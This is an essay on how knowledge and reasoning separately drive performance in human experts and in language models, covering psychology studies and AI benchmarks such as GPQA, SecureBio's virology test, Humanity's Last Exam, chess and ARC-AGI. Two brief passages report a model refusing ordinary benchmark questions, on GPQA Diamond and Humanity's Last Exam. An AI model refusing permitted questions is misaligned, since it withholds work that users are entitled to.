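Direct and indirect effects still leave open whether a given amount of ability helps a novice and an expert equally. Psychologists compare three possibilities by adding a term to the equation for performance:

P = bK + cA + d(K × A) + error

If d is zero, the effects of knowledge and ability add up, and more ability helps everyone equally. If d is negative, knowledge substitutes for ability, so more ability helps people less when they know more. If d is positive, ability makes knowledge more useful, so the people who know the most gain the most from more ability. Researchers sometimes call this last pattern "rich-get-richer".

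Much of this research measures ability by working memory, which correlates closely with fluid reasoning. In a 2002 study by Hambrick and Engle, people listened to a radio broadcast of an invented baseball game, then answered questions about it. A better working memory helped most among people who knew a lot about baseball, which Hahn and Kellogg (2018) cite as a case of the rich getting richer.

Hambrick and Oswald (2005) compared all three possibilities in *Does Domain Knowledge Moderate Involvement of Working Memory Capacity in Higher-Level Cognition?* Participants tracked either baseball players or spaceships that moved by the same rules. Knowing baseball helped people follow the players, but working memory helped too, even among those who knew the game well, and the two advantages were additive.

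Meinz and Hambrick (2010) found the same pattern in 57 pianists who played music they had not seen before. Hambrick and colleagues report that the amount of practice explained 45% of the differences in performance and working memory another 7.4%. Working memory helped pianists with a lot of practice about as much as those with little. Pianists who practised more did not have noticeably better working memories, so the effects of practice and working memory are easy to separate. But 57 people are too few to rule out a moderate interaction between the two, and hours of practice only roughly measure what a pianist has learned.

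Some evidence suggests that expertise can substitute for ability. In one study, 67 people with varying experience of geology mapped the rock structure of an area from what they could see on the surface. Spatial ability helped only those who knew less geology. Of 15 studies that Hambrick and colleagues reviewed, three found that expertise reduced the effect of ability, ten did not, and two were mixed or unclear. That count is only weak evidence against substitution, because many of the studies were too small to detect it.

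The largest dataset comes from the US military, which tested people on hands-on tasks from their own jobs. Hambrick and colleagues analysed the results for 10,088 people in 31 jobs. Ability correlated 0.34 with performance in the first year and around 0.20 after that, without falling further. The interaction between ability and experience was slightly negative but explained only 0.05% of the differences in performance. An earlier analysis of data from the same project found that even after more than three years, the lowest-scoring recruits had not reached the level at which the highest-scoring ones started.

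This is good evidence that the benefits of ability and experience add up in ordinary jobs, although years of service measure knowledge only indirectly. It is less clear that they do in every field. Burgoyne and colleagues suggest that in chess, experts may be able to avoid relying on general ability, but not in tasks such as sight-reading music, where new material keeps arriving and the player has to respond at once.

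Hambrick and colleagues cite an analysis of the GRE, a set of exams for applicants to American graduate schools, in which subject exams predicted research success better than the general exam did. This was true even though research requires new results, so ability might be expected to matter more there. After statistical corrections, scores on the subject exams correlated 0.24 with how often other researchers later cited a person's work, compared with 0.20 for the general exam. For the amount of research people produced, the correlations were 0.21 and 0.10. However, a subject exam also reflects the ability that went into learning the subject.

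### Chess players outside their own openings

All these studies compare different people, who may differ in motivation or practice as well as in knowledge and ability. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving*, avoided this by comparing expert chess players with themselves. In their experiment, the one Chassy and Gobet cite, players did about 200 Elo points better in the openings they specialized in than in others.

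Strong chess players specialise in a few openings, each of which tends to lead to certain kinds of position. Bilalić and colleagues asked players of similar strength who specialised in different openings to recall positions and solve problems. Players did better at both tasks when the positions came from their own openings, and a weaker player who knew the opening could match a stronger one who did not.

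The players also considered fewer alternatives, and followed each one further, in their own openings than in unfamiliar ones. Gobet's masters had differed from his class A players in much the same way. Someone who saw only the depth of a player's calculation might attribute it to better reasoning, when the player simply knew the opening.

The 200 points are an estimate of how much specialised knowledge adds to a master's strength, but the rest of that strength is not all general reasoning. A master who faces an unfamiliar opening still knows many tactical patterns and endgames that occur in every kind of game. Because the experiment removed only the most specialised knowledge, the estimate is a lower limit on how much of an expert's strength depends on knowledge as a whole.

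### Learning that stays in one field

Bilalić and colleagues concluded that researchers are unlikely to find general problem-solving strategies to teach future experts in any field. If chess players did learn such strategies, they should also get better at other things. Psychologists call it far transfer when training in one field improves performance in another that shares little content with it.

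An analysis of many studies, cited by Hambrick and colleagues, found that chess players score higher than other people on tests of general ability. This does not show that chess improves reasoning. People with higher ability may be more likely to take up the game, or less likely to give it up because they win more often.

Experiments can separate these explanations by comparing children who are taught chess with children who are not. In *Do the Benefits of Chess Instruction Transfer to Academic and Cognitive Skills?* (2016), Sala and Gobet found that children who had chess lessons gained about a third of a standard deviation more than those who did not. But hardly any of the studies gave the comparison group a new activity of its own, so some of the difference may have arisen because the chess group tried harder when taking part in something new.

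In *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017), Sala and Gobet reviewed experiments on chess lessons, music lessons and working-memory training. Better-designed experiments found smaller benefits, and when the comparison group also had a new activity, little or no benefit remained. This is fairly strong evidence against far transfer from these kinds of training, though the programs were much shorter than the years it takes to become an expert.

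Broader education may work differently. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, combined studies of more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of schooling raises IQ by one to five points. School covers many subjects and also teaches skills that IQ tests use directly, so it is unclear how much of this gain is far transfer. Still, the finding suggests that the poor results for chess and music lessons may not apply to training across many fields.

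### Applying the human results to language models

Researchers cannot apply these correlations directly to language models, because a correlation depends on how much the members of a group differ. Suppose performance is the sum of reasoning and knowledge, and the two are unrelated. In a group that varies equally in both, each explains half of the variance in performance. In a group where knowledge varies three times as widely as reasoning, knowledge explains 9/(9 + 1), or 90%, of the variance, even though one more unit of reasoning improves performance by the same amount in both groups.

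Language models can differ in knowledge far more than people do, because developers can train one model on thousands of times as much text as another. Comparing small and large models could therefore make knowledge look more important than it is in any one model. Comparing only the largest models could have the opposite effect if they all learned from much the same text and so differed little in what they know.

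The effect of ability on knowledge may not carry over from people to AI models either. People with higher ability tend to know more about their jobs partly because they learn more in the same amount of time. A developer can give a model more knowledge by adding text to its training data, even if its reasoning doesn't improve. Knowledge and reasoning may still rise together across models because developers often improve both at once, but that would not show that one causes the other.

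The design of the chess-opening experiment carries over better to language models, because it compares each player only with themselves. Researchers can give the same model problems from a field it knows well and equally hard problems from a field it knows poorly. Identifying those fields is difficult because, while a chess player can name the openings they play, nobody has a complete list of what a language model has learned.

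## How the choice of human comparison affects claims of superhuman skill

Most claims that a model is superhuman rest on comparing its test score with people's. People specialise and language models do not, so the result depends heavily on who takes the test and which questions it includes. A simple model shows how large the effect can be.

### Facts and steps

Suppose a question requires m facts and n steps of reasoning. A test-taker knows each fact with probability f and gets each step right with probability s. The chance of a right answer is then

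P = f^m × s^n

This assumes that the facts and steps are independent, so that knowing one fact makes a person no more likely to know another. It also leaves out lucky guesses and ways to work around a missing fact.

A hypothetical test covers ten fields, and each question needs three facts and four steps. A human specialist has f = 0.95 in one field, f = 0.2 in the other nine, and s = 0.97 in all ten. A language model has f = 0.9 and s = 0.9 in every field.

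Specialist, own field: 0.95^3 × 0.97^4 ≈ 0.76

Specialist, any other field: 0.2^3 × 0.97^4 ≈ 0.007

Specialist, average over ten fields: (0.76 + 9 × 0.007) / 10 ≈ 0.08

Model, every field: 0.9^3 × 0.9^4 ≈ 0.48

The model scores 48% and the specialist 8%, entirely because the model knows more fields. The model gets one step in ten wrong, compared with about one in thirty-three for the specialist.

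The independence assumption exaggerates the gap, because someone who knows two facts about a virus probably knows a third. At the opposite extreme, where a test-taker knows either all three facts or none, the specialist would average 24% and the model 59%, about 2.4 times as high.

A single score is not enough to determine f and s. A model with f = 0.8 and s = 0.983 would also score 48%, although it has less knowledge and better reasoning skill than the specialist.

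### Experts and outsiders on science questions

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) is a multiple-choice test in biology, physics and chemistry with four options per question. Its makers tested people inside and outside each field. LabIndex, an online catalogue of AI tests, reports that experts with PhDs in the field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they recognised in retrospect. Skilled non-experts scored 34%, even with unrestricted web access.

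Random guessing would give 25%. If people guess whenever they do not know, a score of x means they worked out (x − 0.25) / 0.75 of the answers. By that estimate, the non-experts worked out 12% and the experts 53%. The non-experts, though skilled in other fields, scored far below the experts even with web search, perhaps because they did not know what to look for or lacked techniques that are hard to learn from a web page.

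Developers usually report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. In October 2024 Anthropic reported 65% for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI, a research group, measured 55% over 16 runs. By September 2026 the top score in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* results was 95.45%, from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and Vals AI had stopped running the test on new models. The test can measure little further improvement, since up to 8% of the questions may be invalid.

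The human score on Diamond is less certain than the models' scores. LabIndex gives 81.3%, but *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives about 70%. A model that scored 75% would outperform the experts only by the lower figure. The 81.3% comes from the experts who checked the questions. Their answers also helped decide which questions went into Diamond, so that figure probably overstates how well other experts would do.

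A model's score can also understate its knowledge. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5's score on Diamond fell from 93% to 56% when testers counted its refusals as failures.

### Matching questions to each specialist

GPQA's experts answered questions in their own fields, but nobody with a PhD in biology has studied all of biology. SecureBio, an organisation that works on preventing pandemics, matched people to questions more closely in its Virology Capabilities Test. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how 68 virologists wrote more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory work. A typical question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed the questions, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web, which left 322. To get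 a human score, SecureBio asked virologists which areas they knew best and gave them only questions from those areas.

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* notes that the virologists averaged 22.1%, even with internet access. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test. Those scores come from different sets of questions, so it is fairer to compare o3 with each virologist on the questions that virologist answered, where o3 beat 94% of them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a similar warning about SecureBio's test on dangerous human pathogens, where the human score also comes from questions tailored to each expert.

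Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist. It came out months before developers released "reasoning models", which they train to write a long chain of thought before answering. This suggests that much of its performance came from stored knowledge, though models without this training could also reason to some extent.

The answer key records what a few virologists agreed on, and according to SecureBio, individual experts were worse than expected at finding that consensus. SecureBio suggests that models may do better because they have learned from the writing of the whole field, which it compares to the wisdom of the crowd. If that is right, a group of virologists who discussed each question might close much of the gap, but the published comparison is with individuals.

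Newer models have a larger lead over virologists. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a version of GPT-5.5 that scored 52.0% and beat every virologist. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of about 54% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Individual human scores can be unreliable when each person answers only a few questions. On another SecureBio test, of very rare biological knowledge, the only expert who outscored GPT-5.5 had answered just two questions. But lucky high scores make it harder for a model to beat every expert, so they do not explain the virology result.

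### An exam with no human score

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) presents a test designed to stay difficult after models had mastered older ones. Nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them academics, wrote questions in more than 100 subjects, from classical ballet to quantum mechanics. The organisers first gave each question to several leading models. A question with an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong, while a multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right. About 13,000 questions went on to human reviewers, and the final exam has 2,500.

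The first scores on Humanity's Last Exam were bound to be low because the organisers had removed questions that models could answer. GPT-4o got 2.7%, OpenAI's o1 got 8.0%, and o3-mini, tested only on the questions without images, got 13.4%. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores were partly by design, but they also say that the scores highlight a significant gap between models and human experts. The scores alone cannot show that, because the organisers did not also remove questions that people could answer. If they had removed every question that a group of experts could answer, those experts would have scored close to zero.

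Models have since improved quickly. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think had the top score in February 2026, at 48.4%. Claude Fable 5 later reached 53% despite refusing 9% of the questions.

Live Science also says that human experts score around 90% in their own fields, but Phan and colleagues report no such result. They do report how often expert reviewers disagreed with the official answers. After the question writers had a chance to respond, the estimated rate was 15.4%, and it was about 18% in a sample from biology, chemistry and health. These disagreement rates are not test scores, but they suggest that even excellent experts would score well below 100%.

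The exam also mixes questions that need very different amounts of knowledge and reasoning. One asks how many paired tendons a particular small bone supports in hummingbirds. Someone who has read the right anatomy paper can answer it with almost no reasoning. Another defines a random process on a network and asks for which kinds of network the process has a certain property. Answering it takes several steps of reasoning. A total score of 53% does not show how a model did on each kind of question.

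### Estimating several skills at once

One alternative is to estimate several skills for each person and model. *Do great minds think alike?* (Gor, Daumé and colleagues, 2024) did this with quizbowl, a trivia game in which each question is a series of clues that get easier. It used more than 300,000 responses from 155 players and about 70 AI systems.

Their method, CAIMIRA, builds on item response theory, which psychologists use to design exams. In its simplest form, the theory gives each test-taker a skill s and each question a difficulty d, and the chance of a right answer is

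P = σ(s − d), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A test-taker whose skill equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. CAIMIRA gives each test-taker five skills and each question five difficulties. It also gives each question five weights, r, which add up to 1 and express how much each skill matters for that question:

P = σ(r1(s1 − d1) + … + r5(s5 − d5))

Suppose a question has a weight of 0.7 on one skill and 0.3 on another. A player whose skill is 1 above the difficulty on the first and 1 below it on the second gets 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which gives a 60% chance of answering correctly. A model with the opposite strengths has a 40% chance. Strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another in this formula, unlike in the fact-and-step model, where no amount of reasoning makes up for a missing fact.

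CAIMIRA estimates the skills from patterns in the responses, and the weights and difficulties from the text of the questions. The researchers then named the five skills after looking at which questions relied on each. People did best at "abductive recall", which means working out what an indirect description refers to when it avoids names and key phrases. Large models such as GPT-4 Turbo often did better than people on historical events. One such clue describes a man killed by a crossbow bolt while besieging a castle (Richard I of England). People and large models both did well on scientific facts. The other two skills involved well-known cultural figures and questions with complicated wording.

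The human lead in abductive recall depends partly on who counts as a human test-taker. Most players had answered only a few dozen questions, so Gor and colleagues also combined them into groups of 5, 10 or 15 and used a majority vote when several had answered the same question. GPT-4 Turbo matched individual players on hard abductive questions, so some of the human lead probably came from combining players. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and they may have seen some of the questions in training because the questions had been public since 2011.

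CAIMIRA's five skills do not separate knowledge from reasoning. Abductive recall needs both, since a player has to interpret the clue and know the answer. But CAIMIRA shows that people and models can have different strengths that an overall score would hide.

### Everyone in the world as the comparison group

Romero and colleagues object that most human scores come from whoever was easy to recruit, such as graduate students or online workers. They propose scales based on how many people in the whole world could answer a question. If p is that proportion, the question's level is

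L = −log_B(p)

With a base B of 10, one person in ten can answer a level 1 question, and one in a hundred can answer a level 2 question.

Nobody has given these tests to a representative sample of the world population, so Romero and colleagues took questions from school tests, reasoning tests and other sources with published human results. They gave a language model each question, along with a description of the original sample and its success rate, and asked it to estimate the success rate for the world population. Another model rated how much each question required each of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge. They then compared these ratings with the estimated success rates to find a base for each kind of demand.

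The bases differed widely, at about 5.1 for knowledge and 17 for attention. About one person in 680 could therefore answer a level-4 question that mainly required knowledge, but only one in 84,000 could answer one that mainly required attention. Romero and colleagues report that, once the scales account for this difference, current AI systems rank higher relative to people in knowledge than in other abilities.

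To check the method, they asked models to estimate a full sample's results from those of one subgroup, such as younger people. This worked well on a set of reasoning tests called ICAR, where the average error was 3 to 4 percentage points. On TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, the average error was 12 to 16 points. The TIMSS estimates correlated with the true results at only about 0.5 to 0.7, while the unadjusted subgroup results correlated at about 0.83. So on TIMSS the adjustment seems to have made the ranking of questions worse, which is a poor sign for the much larger extrapolation to the whole world.

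A world-population scale also measures how rare specialised knowledge is rather than how hard it is to learn. Most people have never studied virology, so a fact that is routine for virologists would count as extremely rare. A model with broad knowledge would therefore rank far above most of humanity even if it knew only what ordinary specialists know.

### Which comparison supports which claim

In the invented example, the model scores 48% in every comparison, but the human score varies. In the last row of the table, a search engine is assumed to raise the specialist's f from 0.2 to 0.8 in unfamiliar fields.

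| People in the comparison | Their score | What it would mean if the model did better |
|---|---|---|
| One specialist, all ten fields | 8% | The model is more useful than one person across these fields |
| One specialist, own field only | 76% | The model answers that field's questions better than a typical specialist |
| Ten specialists, each in their own field | 76% | The model does better than a well-organised team |
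| One specialist with search, all ten fields | 48% | The model offers more than a skilled person could find without it |

A team can also include several people from the same field. If three specialists are each right 76% of the time and their mistakes are independent, their majority vote is right about 85% of the time. A model that beats each specialist individually could still lose to that vote.

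Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, makes similar distinctions. A model could be more accurate than people are on average, than the average of their answers, than the best single person, or than whoever is best on each question. He argues that a model trained only to imitate people can meet any of the first three standards by averaging out their mistakes and combining what different specialists know. Meeting the fourth would require more, such as combining two people's knowledge to answer a question that neither could. Developers now also train models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, so current models may be able to meet the fourth standard in other ways.

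None of the comparisons in the table shows which side reasons better. If both knew every fact they needed, the specialist would score 89% and the model 66%. *SciPredict* (2026), which tests predictions of the results of scientific experiments, moves towards such a comparison. It matched experts to questions in their own specialities, and asked both experts and models the same questions before and after giving them background knowledge.

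One reply is that breadth is a real advantage, whether or not it reflects reasoning skill. A scientist whose experiment has failed wants to know why, and does not care whether the model recalled the answer or inferred it. In its account of the virology test, SecureBio notes that researchers usually ask several colleagues for advice when they get stuck, and that a model can offer something like the combined experience of hundreds of specialists.

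Breadth matters even more for problems that cross fields. Suppose a question needs one fact from the specialist's own field and one from each of two others. The specialist's chance falls to 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.97^4, or about 3%, while the model's stays at 48%. A team of three specialists could reach 76%, but only if they knew to consult one another.

The reply is right about usefulness, but a model that leads because of its breadth may lose that lead on longer tasks. If questions in the invented test needed 20 steps instead of 4, the model would score 9% and the specialist 5% across all ten fields. At 28 steps or more, the specialist would score higher than the model, despite knowing little about nine of the fields.

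## Tests that make stored knowledge useless

In the last section's invented example, the model outscored the specialist because it knew more fields, even though the specialist reasoned better. Researchers can remove that advantage with tasks where stored facts don't help anyone. They keep a task's structure but change its names, positions or symbols so that remembered answers no longer apply, then compare a model's scores on the two versions. A large drop suggests that memory helped with the original, but only if the new version is no harder in other ways.

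### The same questions about a real and an invented world

Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SYNTHWORLDS*, built two collections of articles that contain the same facts under different names. They took a connected set of about 161,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Ryan Reynolds, born in, Vancouver". They then used a language model to rename the people, places and organisations, so Geoffrey Hinton became Caleb Ardent and Toronto became Metrovale. The new names kept the clues that any reader could use, so the University of Toronto became the University of Metrovale. They also shifted every date by the same amount, which kept parents older than their children. They left out figures such as mountain heights, because 8,848 metres would identify Everest under any name.

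A language model then wrote more than 6,000 short articles about the invented world. Gu and colleagues made the second collection by putting the real names back into these articles, so the two collections have the same sentences and links apart from the names.

The first task has 1,200 questions that each combine two to four facts from different articles. One asks who gave his name to the city where Ryan Reynolds was born (George Vancouver). The matching question asks the same about Derek Veylan, who was born in Metronis, a city named after Altheon Metronis. The second task has 1,000 pairs of articles, and a model has to get from one article in each pair to the other by following links, in at most 30 steps.

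Gu and colleagues define the knowledge advantage gap, KA, as

KA = P_R − P_S

where P_R is the model's score in the real world and P_S its score in the invented one. For the questions, they scored answers from 0 to 100 by how many words they shared with the correct answer.

| What the model could use | GPT-5-mini: real, invented (gap) | Gemini 2.0 Flash: real, invented (gap) |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 21.6, 0.2 (21.4) | 19.4, 0.6 (18.8) |
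| One search of the articles | 49.8, 24.4 (25.4) | 37.3, 17.2 (20.1) |
| Searches alternating with reasoning | 54.3, 38.1 (16.2) | 46.8, 38.3 (8.5) |
| Ten articles, including all those needed | 88.1, 90.1 (−2.0) | 75.4, 80.3 (−4.9) |

With memory only, scores in the invented world were bound to be close to zero, since no model could have learned where the fictional Derek Veylan was born. In the last section's formula, P = f^m × s^n, the chance f of knowing each fact is zero, so the score is zero however good the reasoning, s, is. The gap of about 20 points measures how much the models remembered about the real world, not how well they reason.

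The bottom row is more informative about reasoning. When the models had all the articles they needed, they scored slightly higher in the invented world, and two open-weight OpenAI models scored 9 and 10 points higher there. Gu and colleagues suggest that remembered facts distract models from the text in front of them. These results are good evidence that invented names did not make the questions harder, and that these models could combine a few facts they had not seen before.

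The gap that remained when the models had to search probably came mostly from finding the facts, and little of it from reasoning about them. The search software, which itself relied on a language model, found 56% of the needed articles about the real world but only 45% of those about the invented one. When a model missed an article about the real world, it could also fall back on memory.

Memory helped in a different way on the link-following task. When GPT-5-mini saw only the links on each page, it reached the target 51% of the time in the real world and 20% in the invented one. When it could also read the articles, it succeeded 52% and 31% of the time. One model trying to reach the article on the Brussels metropolitan area wrote that Ghent is in Belgium and so probably linked to pages about Brussels, although no article it had visited mentioned Belgium. With only links, GPT-5-mini referred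 to something it had not come across in 48% of its steps. Someone without this knowledge has to explore more, even if they reason equally well.

Renaming removes only facts about particular people, places and organisations. In the invented world, a model can still use general facts, such as that universities have students and that a parent's parent is a grandparent. It can also use almost all of its procedural knowledge, which may come from thousands of similar questions in training.

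### Chess positions that nobody has studied

Public chess databases show how often people have reached each position, so a test can vary familiarity by degrees. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker used these counts in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) to estimate which positions models had probably met in training. They assembled 500 positions in each of three classes. Familiar positions had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. For the intermediate class, they played ten random legal moves for each side from the start of a game and discarded any resulting position that was in the database. For the unfamiliar class, they put the kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares, much as Chase and Simon had scattered pieces in their memory experiment.

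Each model received a position as a line of text and had to name the best move. Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person, rated the position before and after that move in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The loss was

loss = min(max(0, before − after), 1000)

A loss below 10 is about as good as Stockfish's own choice, and a loss well over 100 is a blunder. Illegal moves counted as 1,000. Pleiss and colleagues then defined a generalization ratio:

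R = average loss on unfamiliar positions / average loss on familiar positions

A model that played equally well on both would have a ratio of 1. The table gives average losses, with the percentage of illegal moves in brackets.

| Model and reasoning setting | Familiar | Intermediate | Unfamiliar | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 648 (63%) | 893 (82%) | 989 (96%) | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o | 175 (14%) | 514 (28%) | 849 (68%) | 4.9 |
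| GPT-5, minimal | 56 (3%) | 441 (21%) | 838 (65%) | 15 |
| GPT-5, moderate | 9 (0%) | 70 (0%) | 287 (12%) | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, lowest | 35 (2%) | 434 (17%) | 830 (72%) | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, lowest | 14 (0.2%) | 207 (8%) | 729 (52%) | 52 |

The GPT rows come from a second analysis, which used a different move notation and a shallower Stockfish search. In the main analysis, GPT-5's ratios are about 16 and 25.

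The comparison across companies used the lowest reasoning settings, so it does not show how well Claude and Gemini play when they can think at length. Pleiss and colleagues also limited Claude's answers to 1,024 tokens (word fragments), which cut off 40% of its answers on unfamiliar positions. Excluding those answers lowers its rate of illegal moves on unfamiliar positions from 72% to 54%.

Every model played worse as positions became less familiar, but the ratio is a poor way to rank them. Gemini had the lowest loss in every class among the models tested with little or no reasoning, yet it had the highest ratio because it played familiar positions so well. GPT-5's ratio rose with more reasoning even though its loss on unfamiliar positions fell by about two thirds. Pleiss and colleagues point out that the ratio means little for a model that plays familiar positions no better than chance,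 as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o did.

Illegal moves are better evidence of a failure to generalize. The rules of chess are the same in every position, so a player who has mastered them may need more time in an unfamiliar position but should not break them more often. Part of the increase has a simpler cause, because most moves are illegal for a player in check, and the player to move was in check in 54% of the unfamiliar positions but only 0.4% of the familiar ones. Positions with a check produced 57% to 97% of the illegal moves in the unfamiliar class, depending on the model. But illegal moves also became more common in positions without a check, where GPT-4o's rate rose from 33% in the intermediate class to 52% in the unfamiliar one.

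A model may learn which moves are legal in the kinds of position it has seen without learning rules that cover every board. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained small chess-only models from scratch and so knew exactly what was in their training data. A model trained on 13 million puzzle positions made legal moves on 98.5% of new puzzle positions, while one trained on about 55,000 positions from full games did so on 28.3%. The first model also had far more data, so the experiment cannot show how much of the difference came from the kind of position.

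Move quality is harder to interpret than legality. Pleiss and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that learned by playing against itself, without using human games. It made no illegal moves, but its average loss was 3.9 centipawns in its best class and 53.7 in its worst, almost 14 times as high. That ratio is close to the one for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Some classes of position may be harder to play well. Random boards may also have been unfamiliar to Leela, if its practice games began from the normal starting position.

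#### How much reasoning helped

GPT-5 at its moderate setting used about 3,400 tokens on a familiar position and 17,000 on an unfamiliar one. Pleiss and colleagues calculate that each 1,000 tokens reduced its loss by 22.5% on familiar positions, 7.2% on intermediate ones and 3.8% on unfamiliar ones. They conclude that a chain of thought mainly amplifies memorization.

These numbers are weak evidence for that conclusion. Each is the total percentage reduction divided by the thousands of tokens used, so it shrinks when a model thinks for longer. The total reductions were 77%, 85% and 65%. Reasoning also cut illegal moves on unfamiliar positions from 65% to 12%. Reasoning therefore helped a lot even where memory should have been least useful, though GPT-5 still played those positions badly.

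Whole games of chess give similar results, since they soon leave well-known positions. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had 44 models play against an opponent that moved at random. The models could ask for a list of legal moves. Models trained to reason won 45% of their games on average, and the others won 0.7%. Most of the other models' games ended because the model failed to give a valid reply, so the gap partly reflects how well the models followed instructions. OpenAI's o3, at its medium setting, won all 30 of its games.

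### Learning a new rule from a few examples

In 2019 Chollet proposed defining intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes general intelligence as the ability to learn skills efficiently and solve new problems that the system was not designed or trained to handle.

Chollet wrote a set of puzzles, now known as ARC-AGI-1, as a first attempt to measure this. Each puzzle typically shows three pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be to move a blue shape down one square and turn it red. The solver has two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only ideas that children usually have by the age of four, such as objects, simple shapes and small numbers. Every puzzle has a different rule, so remembering the answer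 to one should not help with another.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025, with rules that take people about 300 seconds to work out instead of 30. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with short games on a coloured grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the score for each level depends on how many actions the player needs:

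S = (h / a)²

Here a is the number of actions the model took and h is the number a fairly good human player took. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Beating the human number earns a small bonus. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights are 1 to 5, so completing only the first three levels at human efficiency earns 6/15, or 40%.

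This is the closest of these tests to Chollet's definition, because it counts how much experience a player needs. However, it counts only experience within the game, not practice on the thousands of other games a model may have played in training.

#### Scores and costs

| Test and date | System | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, November 2025 | NVARC, that year's competition winner | 24% | $0.20 per puzzle |
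| ARC-AGI-2, late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 per puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-2, late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with added software that checks and revises its answers | 54% | $31 per puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-3, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up | 62.7% | about $475 per game |
| ARC-AGI-3, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's set-up | 99.9% | about $340 per game |

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 have since risen further. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the latest competition with 91.25% and that three other teams passed 85%. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) adds that the test puzzles were hidden and that Chen received the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. These systems can run on modest hardware. Frieder's *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026) describes one, built on an open-weight model, that scored 87.22%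 on the public leaderboard in twelve hours on four graphics cards.

Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was faster still. When the test launched in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. By December, Faisal reports, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% in OpenAI's set-up. The cost per game in the table is the price of a full run, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, divided by the 55 games in the test set. The human testers cost about $13 per game attempted.

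GPT-6 Astra was also efficient, which ARC-AGI-3 measures by the number of actions taken. For each level, ARC Prize compared Astra's count with the median among people who completed that level, which leaves out those who got stuck. At its highest reasoning setting, in OpenAI's set-up, Astra needed fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. A language model can therefore learn new rules from little experience, at least in games of this kind.

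The games were the same in both September tests, so novelty explains little of the difference between the scores. In the standard set-up, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. OpenAI's set-up also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect in July with GPT-5.6. In one game, no leading model had passed the first level in the official set-up, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels when it could keep its reasoning. A low score on an unfamiliar task can therefore mean that a model lost track of what it had already worked out.

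#### Signs that models know the format

Models seem to have been trained on ARC puzzles or very similar ones. Testers give models the grids as numbers. While solving one, Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which are the colours ARC uses. Its instructions contained no reference to ARC or to which colour each number stood for.

The ARC Prize Foundation believes that training on large numbers of similar puzzles, deliberate or not, has raised scores on the first two tests. A developer can ask a model to write new puzzles, have it solve them, check the answers automatically and train it on the correct solutions. Millions of such puzzles could cover most of the rules that the hidden test uses. The model could then pass the test by applying rules it has practised instead of learning new ones, even though it has never seen the test's answers.

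The foundation deliberately made the hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones. An early experiment suggested that preparing for particular games would not help with others. Researchers had written software with a few games in mind, and it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another game.

Chollet and colleagues generalize from such results, arguing that AI models reason well only in fields where they have enough knowledge and can check their answers, whereas human reasoning is not tied to knowledge in this way. The research on human expertise does not support such a sharp contrast, because people in the football and chess-opening studies also did worse where they knew less.

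### Unfamiliar alphabets and missing answers

Letter puzzles need hardly any knowledge beyond the order of the alphabet. If "ab" changes to "ac", then "gh" should change to "gi", because the second letter moves forward one place. Researchers can replace the alphabet with an unfamiliar list of symbols, such as * @ % & !. If "* @" changes to "* %", then "% &" should change to "% !". The rule is the same, but the solver has to read the order from the list instead of remembering it.

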